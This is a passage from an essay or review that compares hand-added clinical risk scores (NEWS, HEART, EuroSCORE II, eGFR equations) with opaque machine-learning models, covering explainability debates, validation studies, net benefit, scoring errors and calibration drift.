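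Experiments on heatmaps, which are meant to show the areas a network relied on, support these worries. Grote describes a study that compared heatmaps from a trained network with those from a network with random weights. The random network had learned nothing, so its heatmaps should have looked quite different, but several popular methods often produced similar ones for both. A later study found similar problems in medical networks.

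Newer reviews still report these problems. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, heatmaps often highlight surgical staples or pen marks unrelated to the disease. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* reports that slight noise in a heart tracing can move the highlighted area a long way without changing the prediction.

Cinà and colleagues summarise a related 2021 argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. But they argue that for a single patient, a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and has to rely on intuition. Cinà and colleagues think this problem applies mostly to images. A highlighted kidney doesn't prove that the network recognised a kidney, but if an explanation names the patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that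 means. The distinction is fair, but the doctor still doesn't know whether the prediction really depended on glucose.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explaining an algorithm's output only shifts the problem of trust to the explanation. If a second program explains a skin cancer network's output in terms of a mole's size, shape and colour, the doctor needs a reason to trust that program, which may be just as hard to check. This is a good argument against explanation programs, but it doesn't apply to a score like 2HELPS2B, because its printed table is the model.

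Their alternative is computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adopt four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- tests against known answers and real-world data
- checks that results don't depend on some quirk of the model's design
- a record of past successes and failures
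- the judgement of experts

Grote finds this promising but too vague. The formal definition requires only that results from a reliable process be more likely to be trustworthy than lucky results from an unreliable one. If the old tool is right 55% of the time, a new one that is right 60% of the time might count as reliable. A hospital needs minimum standards for accuracy and robustness, which the theory doesn't supply.

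Durán and Jongsma also see limits to what reliability can justify. Suppose a reliable model finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are acting for safety's sake and both can believe the model, but its accuracy doesn't determine which of them is right. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

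### Where models differ from drugs

A tablet has the same contents in every hospital, but a model's inputs vary between hospitals even if its code does not. Grote notes that results from drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, though philosophers dispute how far, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One network for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many photographs that it could not grade. Suppliers also revise models, as with the mammogram program Transpara.

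London's answer is to test a model on varied data sets, find the conditions under which it fails, and keep checking it as clinical practice changes. Local validation and monitoring after release address much of the objection. But the need for them implies that evidence for a model goes out of date sooner than evidence for a drug, so hospitals should accept opaque models only on stricter terms.

Another difference concerns individual patients. A trial or validation study reports averages, while a doctor has to judge one case. Suppose a model finds 80% of ill patients overall. It might find 85% of those in a group that makes up nine-tenths of ill patients, but only 35% of the rest:

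(0.9 × 85%) + (0.1 × 35%) = 80%

The average result of a drug trial can hide similar differences. But with many drugs, the doctor can monitor the patient's response, for example by measuring blood pressure, and stop the drug if it isn't working. A risk prediction can seldom be checked this way before the outcome occurs, and even afterwards, one patient who stays well after a prediction of 20% doesn't show whether the prediction was accurate. Readable scores have this problem too, since the risk printed beside a total is an average, but the doctor can at least see what the score leaves out. For an opaque model, the best protection is to use it only for the kinds of patients for whom it has proved accurate, and to require independent evidence, such as a blood test, before any drastic step.

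Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London that some models, unlike drugs, make decisions. They imagine a well-tested model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A doctor who understood the faulty reasoning and followed it anyway deserves more blame than one who had no way of seeing it. Readability therefore affects who is responsible, even when two models are equally accurate.

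Durán and Jongsma respond that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand. Cinà and colleagues argue the opposite, pointing out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines and that they need to know how the machines can fail. But people can learn how a machine fails by testing it, without understanding everything inside it, so the example supports training users at least as much as it supports readable models.

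### What doctors owe patients

Yoon and colleagues distinguish between why a treatment works and why a doctor recommends it. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't fully explain its mechanism, but can tell the patient that it has helped other people with the same diagnosis. With an opaque model, the doctor may only be able to say that the software rated the patient as high-risk and how often such ratings are right.

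Durán and Jongsma think patients mainly need to know their options and the risks of each. If a tool suggests only the treatment that extends life the most, a patient who would rather suffer less loses a choice, even if the tool is fully readable. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

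This answer is good enough when the patient makes the final choice, but much weaker when a hospital uses a tool to deny someone treatment. Babic and colleagues make an exception for such cases. If a model's predictions of kidney damage determined who got scarce dialysis machines, they would choose a readable model even if it were less accurate, because a fair procedure requires clear reasons fixed in advance.

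### The same evidence for a card and a network

Apart from that exception, supporters of testing require the same evidence for scoring rules as for learned models. They give NEWS2 no credit for fitting on a printed chart. This standard is a problem for many scoring rules, because few have been evaluated in an impact study.

Holding both kinds of tool to the same standard need not mean testing them the same amount. A chart with seven entries can go wrong in fewer ways than a network that takes in 15,000 numbers, and Grote notes that a large number of inputs makes deep networks especially vulnerable to changes of setting. Readability still has some value on this view, because supervisors can rule out certain faults by reading the chart.

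Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy, since hospitals can ask for both. They are right when a readable tool performs as well as an opaque one. The disagreement is about cases in which the readable tool performs worse, where the size of the difference matters.

### What supervisors need

A hospital first needs a test set of its own patients, with known outcomes, that the supplier has never seen. If the set is small, the estimate of the model's accuracy will be imprecise. For example, if a model finds 40 of 50 ill patients, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The five Swedish emergency departments in the study by Lindow and colleagues each saw about 56 cases of blocked arteries a year, so one department would need most of a year to collect 50. Hospitals can collect enough cases sooner by pooling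 their data, but a model can fail at one hospital and still have a good pooled average.

The tests should also include the people who will use the tool. In Copenhagen, an opaque program analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected more cases than the dispatchers did, but *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a randomised trial the dispatchers rarely acted adequately on its alerts. The paper suggests that frequent false alarms and the lack of explanation may have undermined their trust. A test on recordings alone could not have shown how dispatchers would respond to the alerts.

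Someone has to track outcomes once the tool is in use, but treatment prompted by its alarms can make it look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If the alarms lead to treatment that prevents deterioration in half of those 40, only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate, and the model's positive predictive value appears to fall from 20% to 10%. A manager could easily mistake the effect of treatment for model drift. A hospital can avoid this mistake by introducing the tool on some wards before others, in random order, and comparing patient outcomes on wards with and without it.

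Finally, someone must have the authority to withdraw the tool, preferably under limits that the hospital sets before anyone becomes attached to it. For example, the hospital might suspend a model if its sensitivity falls clearly below that of the rule it replaced. Staff also need to stay in practice with the old rule so that they can use it when the model is switched off.

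## How large the accuracy gap is on ordinary patient records

Many hospital tools work from ordinary records, which are tables of ages, vital signs, blood results and past diagnoses. A learned model and a scoring rule may use much the same facts from these records, whereas a network that reads heart tracings has information that no vital-signs chart contains. Some studies test the method of calculation by giving both tools identical facts, and the accuracy gap is then usually small. The gap can be much larger in studies that also let the learned model use the rest of the record, as a hospital would.

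### Regression and machine learning on the same facts

For several years, the standard reference on this question was *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019). They found 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that had applied both logistic regression and machine learning to clinical data. From 58 of these they extracted 282 pairs of AUROCs, with one value for each method. They then checked the comparisons for sources of bias, such as a flawed test procedure or a longer list of predictors for one method than for the other.

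The average difference between machine learning and regression was zero in the 145 pairs that passed every check, but machine learning was ahead on average in the other 137. Christodoulou and colleagues measured these differences on a log-odds scale. If regression has an AUROC of 0.75, their results correspond to a machine learning AUROC of about 0.81 in the flawed comparisons and 0.75 in the sound ones. The 95% confidence interval for the sound comparisons runs from about 0.71 to 0.78. The review is therefore good evidence against a large average advantage for machine learning, but it doesn't rule out an advantage of 0.02 or 0.03.

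The review also covers an earlier generation of studies. The median study had 1,250 patients and eight outcome events per predictor, which is very little data for a flexible method. Single decision trees were the most common machine learning method, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer. Regression wasn't at its best either, since 63 of the 71 studies didn't mention whether they had considered interactions.

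Most of the studies had not examined calibration or clinical usefulness, so the review could compare only how well the methods ranked patients. It left out images, signals and other data with very many variables. It also counted a comparison as biased if the two methods used different predictors. That is the right choice for testing which method calculates better, but it excludes one of the main reasons to buy a learned model, its ability to use more of the record. The review found 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors, all with a high risk of bias. Machine learning was behind by 0.005 in the median comparison, so a long list of inputs did not help by itself.

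Hu and colleagues explain why regression and machine learning are often about equally accurate. A typical clinical dataset has a small or moderate number of patients, a lot of noise and a few predictors that experts chose because they matter. Most of those predictors raise or lower risk fairly steadily, which regression already handles well. Machine learning helps more when there are many predictors, strong interactions or measurements that change over time, if there are enough patients to learn from.

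### What a hand-added score loses

Even when regression is as accurate as machine learning, a score that a nurse adds up may be less accurate, because the regression has to be converted into points. This conversion lowered AUROC by 0.01 or 0.02 in the heart attack and hip fracture scores described earlier.

Cutting measurements into bands can reduce accuracy more than rounding the weights. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.50 with an outcome that rises steadily with it. Splitting the measurement at the median into "high" and "low" lowers the correlation to 0.40, while using four well-placed bands lowers it only to 0.47. A chart like NEWS2, with several bands for most of its measurements, therefore loses much less accuracy than a checklist of yes-or-no items.

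In 20 of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had grouped some or all of the measurements into categories before fitting the regression, so some of these regressions had already lost part of the accuracy that a points chart loses in the same way. Even so, finding that learned models have no benefit over regression does not show that they have no benefit over a points chart, which is what people who cite the review in defence of charts often need to show.

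### Six early warning scores on the same wards

In the most detailed test of hand-added scores against commercial models, Edelson and colleagues compared six early warning scores at seven American hospitals. Three were the points scores NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were the proprietary AI scores eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, whose maker supplies record software to many American hospitals.

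Patients counted as deteriorating if they died on the ward or went straight from it to intensive care. To calculate the AUROCs, the researchers picked one moment at random from each stay, so that long stays with thousands of readings would not dominate the result. They took all six scores at that moment, checked whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours, and repeated the whole process 100 times.

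Comparing alarms requires a threshold for each score. A NEWS total of 5 is the usual trigger for an urgent review, so Edelson and colleagues chose the threshold on every other score that came closest to the same sensitivity. They then counted the stays in which each score would have raised an alarm at least once:

| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alarm, of 362,926 | Deteriorations caught, of 16,693 | Median warning |
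|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 22 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 | 28 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 31 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 | 20 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 | 31 hours |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 | 26 hours |

eCART caught 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but raised alarms for 41,540 fewer patients. The study covered 56 months, so a typical hospital would have had about 106 fewer patients with alarms each month, while all seven hospitals together would have missed about one more deterioration a month. Put differently, switching from NEWS to eCART would have avoided about 630 false alarms for each extra deterioration missed. NEWS did give nine more hours of warning, probably in part because it goes off so much more readily.

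Net benefit combines both differences into one number. If a hospital would accept 19 false alarms to find one deteriorating patient (a threshold of 5%), NEWS has a net benefit of 0.024 per stay and eCART 0.030. The difference is equivalent to finding about six more deteriorating patients per 1,000 stays with no extra false alarms. This substantial gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms, since eCART caught slightly fewer deteriorations.

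Results were similar at the emergency level. With thresholds set to match the specificity of a NEWS total of 7, eCART detected 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and raised alarms for 4,809 fewer patients. It also gave a median of 11 hours' warning, compared with 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index.

But two of the three AI scores did no better than NEWS, so knowing that a score used AI would have helped a purchaser very little in judging its accuracy. The Epic index had a lower AUROC than NEWS in all seven hospitals, and a lower one than MEWS in the hospital with the oldest patients. At the matched threshold, it raised alarms for 6,170 more patients than NEWS but detected 370 fewer deteriorations.

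Edelson and colleagues suggest that eCART leads because its boosted trees can handle interactions and missing values, and because it has dozens of inputs that the other scores lack, especially trends. Two of its most influential inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the previous 24 hours, which none of the other five scores uses. Trends also help with patients whose readings are abnormal but stable. For example, a score without trends may give someone with long-standing atrial fibrillation points for a fast pulse at every check, even though nothing has changed.

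### How far to trust the eCART result

Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, have a financial interest in eCART. Both receive royalties from a patent on it, and Edelson also works for and holds shares in AgileMD, the company that markets it. Churpek took part in the statistical analysis, but so did two Yale researchers with no declared interest. Edelson and colleagues also published results for every score at many thresholds, which makes unflattering results harder to hide. eCART's lead over NEWS was between 0.05 and 0.09 at all seven hospitals. I would be more worried about the researchers' interests if the lead were small or came from one hospital.

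The design may also have affected some scores more than others, because staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, whereas the researchers calculated eCART and the points scores afterwards. If an Epic alert led to treatment that prevented a deterioration, the alert counted as false, which would lower the score's measured accuracy. If an alert prompted a transfer to intensive care, it counted as correct, which would raise it. The results were similar in hospitals with and without mobile alerts.

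The evidence that NEWS outperforms the Epic index is weaker than the evidence that eCART outperforms both. Edelson and colleagues cite earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt in which the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team as deteriorations, which could have favoured the Epic index if staff looked at it before deciding to call.

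Edelson also co-wrote a later validation of eCART, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), so it isn't an independent test either.

### Fifteen Danish hospitals

A larger comparison from Denmark, which did not include eCART, found a smaller gap. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint, covers 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. Its researchers built a boosted-tree model from vital signs, age, sex, blood results and a numerical summary of each patient's medical history. They compared it with NEWS and with two simpler scores at predicting death within 24 hours:

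| Tool | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.932 |
| NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, plus age and sex | 0.908 |
| NEWS | 0.902 |
| NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |

Danish hospitals already use NEWS, so patients with high scores get extra care, which can make NEWS look less accurate than it is. The researchers tried to correct for this by reweighting patients according to how likely they were to receive treatment.

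Adding age and sex to the shortened score raised its AUROC by 0.029, almost as much as the 0.030 gap between the boosted trees and the full NEWS. *Complex models, marginal benefits* therefore suggests that much of a learned model's lead over NEWS could come from facts that would fit on a chart. *The impact of age on predictive performance of NEWS* also found that, in two groups of emergency patients, combining NEWS with age significantly improved its AUROC for deaths in hospital, to 0.86 and 0.82. With age included, NEWS no longer underestimated the risk for patients over 80.

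The net benefit of the boosted trees exceeded that of NEWS by at most 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. If that difference applied to every admission in the study, it would be about 390 deaths identified over five years, or five per hospital per year. The number of lives saved would be smaller, because identifying a patient who is about to die does not always save them.

This is much smaller than the six per 1,000 stays calculated above for eCART, partly because the two figures measure different outcomes. Net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who have the outcome, and death within the next 24 hours is much rarer than a transfer to intensive care or a death at any point in a stay. The AUROC gap was also about half as large.

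The Danish researchers call the gain marginal and suggest that hospitals consider the shortened NEWS, which omits blood pressure and temperature and would save about three minutes per patient encounter. But the shortened score would identify up to 1.7 fewer deaths per 10,000, almost exactly the number that the boosted trees would add. If that loss is too large to accept, a gain of the same size is hard to dismiss.

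### Predicting deaths after heart surgery

Cardiac surgery offers a cleaner test of the method because one study gave every model the same inputs. Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, used the records of 227,087 adults who had heart operations in the UK, of whom 6,258 died in hospital. They fitted several kinds of model to the 18 variables used by EuroSCORE II, the established tool. They trained the models on the earlier 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

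Boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.834 and EuroSCORE II about 0.818. If 1,000 patients who died were each paired with one who survived, the boosted trees would give the higher risk to the patient who died in about 16 more pairs than EuroSCORE II would. There were enough patients to show that this difference is real, but it is well within the range that the 2019 review could not exclude. Calibration did not improve significantly. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, add that the machine learning models drifted less and had a higher net benefit, but that Sinha and colleagues judged the clinical impact modest.

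Some of that small lead may not come from machine learning. The new models were trained on data from British patients, whereas EuroSCORE II came from an earlier group of about 22,000 patients in 43 countries. EuroSCORE II is also a logistic regression that needs a calculator, as Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, so the study doesn't show how a score added up by hand would have performed.

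An earlier meta-analysis, which Leivaditis and colleagues summarise, reported a much larger gap, with an AUROC of 0.88 for machine learning and 0.81 for regression. It pooled the best machine learning model from each of 15 studies, which makes machine learning look more accurate than it is. If a study tries five equally good methods and chance shifts each AUROC by about 0.02, the highest-scoring method will look about 0.02 better than it is.

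### A six-point score against ten algorithms

In *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues (2026) directly compared learned models with hand-added scores for predicting deaths, heart attacks, strokes and other serious heart problems in the 30 days after operations other than heart surgery. They trained ten algorithms at one Istanbul hospital and tested them at another without any adjustment. The scores included AUB-HAS2, which gives one point for each of six facts such as anaemia or emergency surgery, and the older and more widely used Revised Cardiac Risk Index.

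| Tool | AUROC | Events observed per event predicted | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUB-HAS2 | 0.690 | 1.46 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| Revised Cardiac Risk Index | 0.583 | 2.96 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Regression (ridge) | 0.683 | 1.74 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.707 | 1.79 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Histogram gradient boosting | 0.694 | 1.63 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.738 | 2.03 | 0.068 | 0.000 |

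None of the ten algorithms had a significantly higher AUROC than AUB-HAS2, although several beat the Revised Cardiac Risk Index. Comparing the algorithms only with that older index could have made machine learning look successful on the same patients.

Despite the tie in AUROC, the models differ in the table's other columns. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the findings as independent, ranked patients best but never predicted a risk above 7.2%, so it would have flagged nobody at a threshold of 10%. Histogram gradient boosting, a fast version of boosted trees, had a clearly higher net benefit than AUB-HAS2 at that threshold, although their AUROCs were almost identical.

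Every tool predicted too few events, because the second hospital had older patients and far more emergency operations. The underprediction matters most at the 5% threshold. Since 10% of the second hospital's patients had an event, flagging everybody would have had a net benefit of 0.053, higher than that of every tool in the table except naive Bayes. At that threshold, a hospital using AUB-HAS2 or boosted trees with these risk estimates would have done worse than one that used no tool and watched all its patients closely.

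The study is too small to support many firm conclusions. The algorithms learned from 707 patients, of whom only 27 had an event, and the test included only 38 events. Erdoğan and colleagues call their results for the flexible models exploratory. But the study does show that a hospital with a few hundred patients has little reason to expect its own algorithm to beat a good published score.

### Models that read triage notes

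Records also contain text, which a points chart can't use unless someone extracts findings from it. Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, trained models on 174,393 emergency admissions at one site. Some of the models were transformers, the type of neural network used in modern language models, and their input included the free-text notes that staff write when a patient arrives.

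The comparison used average precision, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. NEWS scored 0.12, tree-based models without the notes 0.75, and models with the notes 0.92. Most of the lead over NEWS therefore came from the structured data, and the notes added 0.17.

A lead this large is a reason to check what the models had learned. A triage note can record a nurse's own judgement, so if it says that a patient is on the way to intensive care, the model is repeating a decision already made rather than predicting it. The result also needs testing at other hospitals, where staff may write notes differently. There is still little evidence comparing these models directly with a strong simple score, as is also the case for the large record-trained models described earlier.

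### When to expect a large gap

The number of past cases strongly affects accuracy, and the number with the outcome matters more than the total. Flexible models give erratic results in small studies. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83, with a range of 0.78 to 0.87. Machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, so the best result alone would be misleading.

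A model's risk estimates for individual patients can be unstable even when its average performance is good. Hu and colleagues note that a model developed by the same procedure on another sample of the same size may give the same patient a substantially different risk. The AUROC may hardly change, because errors for different patients cancel out, but a doctor treating one of those patients would get different advice.

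High figures from small studies deserve little weight. In *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of patients with a tear in the wall of the body's main artery and found an average AUROC of 0.891 for predicting early death. But all 40 studies in their review had a high or unclear risk of bias, and the largest had 5,449 patients.

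Extra inputs help most when they add new information, as Hand's formula for overlapping findings also suggests. Heart surgeons chose EuroSCORE II's 18 variables because they matter, and combining them better gained only 0.016. NEWS2, by contrast, leaves out age, frailty and blood results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes.

Repeated measurements are an especially promising source of new information. Two patients who are both breathing 20 times a minute get the same points on the NEWS2 chart, even if one has been at 20 all week and the other was at 13 yesterday. Chiacchia, Lebold and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Organ Support Needs Using Longitudinal Emergency Department Data*, suspect that relying on readings from a single moment limits the sensitivity of existing scores. A chart could award a point for a rapid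 rise, but a nurse would then have to look up old readings, and each added trend would make the score slower to add up. Computers therefore have a clear practical advantage in using repeated measurements, but much less of one when doctors assess a risk only once, before an operation.

The size of the gap also depends on which score the model is compared with. A 2026 review that Leivaditis and colleagues describe found that machine learning led by between 0.006 and 0.42 in AUROC across 13 studies of cardiac surgery. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a lead of 0.42 means the other score's AUROC was 0.58 or less, which is close to guessing. Magouliotis and colleagues give an example of a weak comparison. EuroSCORE II is known to underestimate deaths after surgery for aortic dissection, so beating it there proves little. A nine-variable score designed for these patients, which has been tested on three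 continents, would be a much harder test.

Before buying a learned model, a hospital that already uses NEWS could test the model on its own past patients against both NEWS and NEWS with age added. If adding age closes most of the gap, the hospital can get most of the benefit from a score that nurses can still check by hand. If a large gap remains, as eCART's results suggest it might, the model is probably using information that a chart can't easily include.

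## How each kind of tool goes wrong, and who can notice

Two tools with the same AUROC can fail in quite different ways, and the supervision each one needs depends on how it tends to fail and who has the information to notice. If a nurse adds up a chart wrongly, a colleague can find the mistake in half a minute. A network that has learned to recognise a hospital instead of a disease is harder to catch, because its results can look excellent to everyone who works there.

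### Slips on the chart

*‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of vital signs from 200 patients on a British surgical ward. Nurses there scored five vital signs on paper and were supposed to raise an alert if the total reached 4 or any single sign scored 3. Research nurses copied every chart twice, and the researchers recalculated the scores.

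Of the 13,079 complete sets, 16.9% contained a scoring error. About four in five of these errors did not change whether the score called for an alert. The rest led to 298 missed alerts and 116 false ones. Across complete and incomplete sets, nurses failed to record an alerting score in 515 of the 1,554 cases that called for one, or a third. Nurses got the total wrong 3% of the time when it stayed at 0, but 55% of the time when it changed after at least three zeros in a row.

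Other hospitals have similar problems. *A Protocolised Once a Day Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) Measurement* found that about one in five of the totals nurses wrote down was wrong. The review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* cites a study in which staff miscalculated NEWS for 18.9% of patients.

Some of these errors may reflect clinical judgement. When nurses on the surgical ward wrongly recorded no alert, the patient's next readings called for no alert 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correctly scored alert. Clifton and colleagues infer that the nurses knew something the score did not include. But accidental slips could also explain the difference, because a slip is most likely to cancel an alert when the total only just reaches the threshold, and borderline patients are more likely to be back below it at the next check.

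People can also distort a score on purpose. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a nurse says that staff may rate a patient's risk higher than it is because a doctor will approve restraints only if the score is high. Recomputing the total would not reveal this, because the false entries are added correctly.

Software can add up the points. *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* (Dean, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that accuracy at an American children's hospital rose from 71% to 100% once the electronic record calculated the total. The typical delay before a score appeared in the record fell from 54 minutes to 20. The team could identify only scores that were too low, and only in patients who had already needed urgent help. They warn that nurses may come to understand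 the score less well and may struggle to calculate it when the computers are down.

Calculating a score more accurately does not necessarily improve its predictions. In *AutoPEWS*, automation raised the accuracy of the breathing part of a children's score from 86% to nearly 100%, but the AUROC for predicting calls to the rapid response team rose by only 0.01, which could be due to chance.

Automating a score also replaces isolated mistakes with the possibility of a single error that affects every patient's score. In 2016 Britain's medicines regulator warned family doctors that a widely used records program had been miscalculating QRISK2, a published formula for heart risk, for some patients. Although the formula was public, doctors saw only the program's result.

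### When two doctors give different points

The HEART score helps emergency doctors decide which patients with chest pain can go home. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, and a total of 3 or less means low risk. *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* (Mosley, Davis and Truax, 2025) reports 75 cases in which a trainee and a supervising doctor separately scored the same patient. In 14 cases (18.7%), one doctor's total allowed the patient to go home and the other's did not.

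Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.26, apparently for the exact total. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.58 for whether the total is above 3, which is the decision that matters. Mosley and colleagues call the agreement good, which seems generous when nearly one patient in five could go home or stay depending on who did the scoring.

The doctors differed most often over the heart tracing and the history. Conflicting decisions fell from 12 in 50 to 2 in 25 when the doctors used a printed form that spelled out the items, though with so few patients this could be chance. *Evaluation of Providers' Assessment of Clinical History When Using the HEART Score*, a Saudi survey, found that 43% of emergency physicians gave too many points for the history to a patient in obvious distress, compared with 33% of cardiologists.

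Neither doctor can detect this problem alone, because each total is a correct sum of that doctor's own judgements. Someone has to compare their scores for the same patients. Learned models have the same problem if their inputs include nurses' or doctors' assessments.

### Rules used on the wrong patients, or for too long

A rule can also fail when everybody scores it correctly. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares patients with and without sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, across nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the recorded variables differed significantly between the two groups, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. Fixed sepsis scores lost accuracy in services where the variables they use no longer separated the groups, while the accuracy of learned models was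 steadier. A fast pulse, for example, is weaker evidence of sepsis on a unit where most patients have one.

Published risk equations for heart disease can become inaccurate when used far from where they were developed, or long afterwards. The Pooled Cohort Equations need a computer or calculator, but they use a short list of facts and anyone can read them. American heart associations introduced them in 2013, using four American studies with more than 24,000 participants, according to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested them on 79,497 Chinese adults and found that they overestimated ten-year risk by 34.9% in men and 15.1% in women.

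Using an American equation for Chinese patients cannot be the whole problem, because an equation designed for China also overestimated, by 17.7% in men and 48.2% in women.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, probably explain part of why the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate risk. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that the equations overestimated risk in a large American population as a whole, but that their predictions were close to actual outcomes among people who had not taken statins, except in the highest-risk tenth. PREVENT, the newer American equations, underestimated risk in this untreated group.

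A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin wants to know the patient's risk without one. Refitting a risk equation to modern patients, many of whom take statins, can improve its calibration on average but make it worse for this decision because, as with asthma and pneumonia, the records include patients who had the treatment the tool is supposed to guide.

A doctor in a clinic could not have noticed the drift. Suppose a doctor follows 300 patients whose predicted risk is 10%. The doctor should expect 30 events, but chance could easily produce anything from 20 to 40. If the true risk were 7.5%, there would be about 22 events, which is still within that range. Finding the error requires following tens of thousands of patients for years, and a guideline body then has to correct it.

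The correction came in 2026, when the American guideline recommended PREVENT and also changed the risk thresholds. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the new rules to 6,098 adults. The rules moved 16.4% of them to a lower risk category and 13.1% to a higher one, and lowered the share who should be offered a statin from 55.2% to 50.4%.

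### A race term that everyone could read

Doctors judge kidney disease by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. This is awkward to measure, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The first widely used equation appeared in 1999 and included whether the patient was African American. Its developers justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls that claim a misconception without evidence.

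According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the race term raised a Black patient's result by 21.2% in the original equation and by 15.9% in its 2009 successor. A higher result means healthier kidneys. If two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the 2009 equation gives 18 for the one recorded as white, it gives 20.9 (18 × 1.159) for the one recorded as Black. American patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so only the patient recorded as white would qualify.

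The equations, including the race term, were published in medical journals, and many laboratories printed two results on the same report, one for Black patients and one for everybody else. Yet the term remained through a simplification in 2000, a revision in 2006 and new equations in 2009 and 2012.

The race term in the 1999 equation stayed in use partly because it came from data. In the study behind the equation, Black participants had better measured kidney function on average than white participants with the same creatinine, so including race improved the fit. Anyone who checked the equation's average accuracy would have found a reason to keep the term. It also came with an explanation that sounded physiological, so it was less likely than the asthma pattern to surprise a reader. A doctor who objected could do little alone, because laboratories, drug doses and transplant rules all relied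 on the same number.

The challenge came from people who asked whether race belonged in the equation at all. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that several American organisations began to reconsider the race term in 2019. Critics pointed out that clinics had no standard way of recording race and that nobody could say how the term should apply to people of mixed ancestry. Two kidney organisations then set up a task force, which spent ten months comparing 26 approaches and heard from patients and trainees as well as experts. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that in 2021 the task force recommended a refitted equation without race for every American laboratory.

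Readability did eventually help. Critics could identify the exact multiplier and work out how it affected a particular patient, and laboratories could swap one equation for another. But the correction took 22 years, so a supervisor should not assume that a fault will be corrected just because it is visible.

### Shortcuts and badly chosen targets

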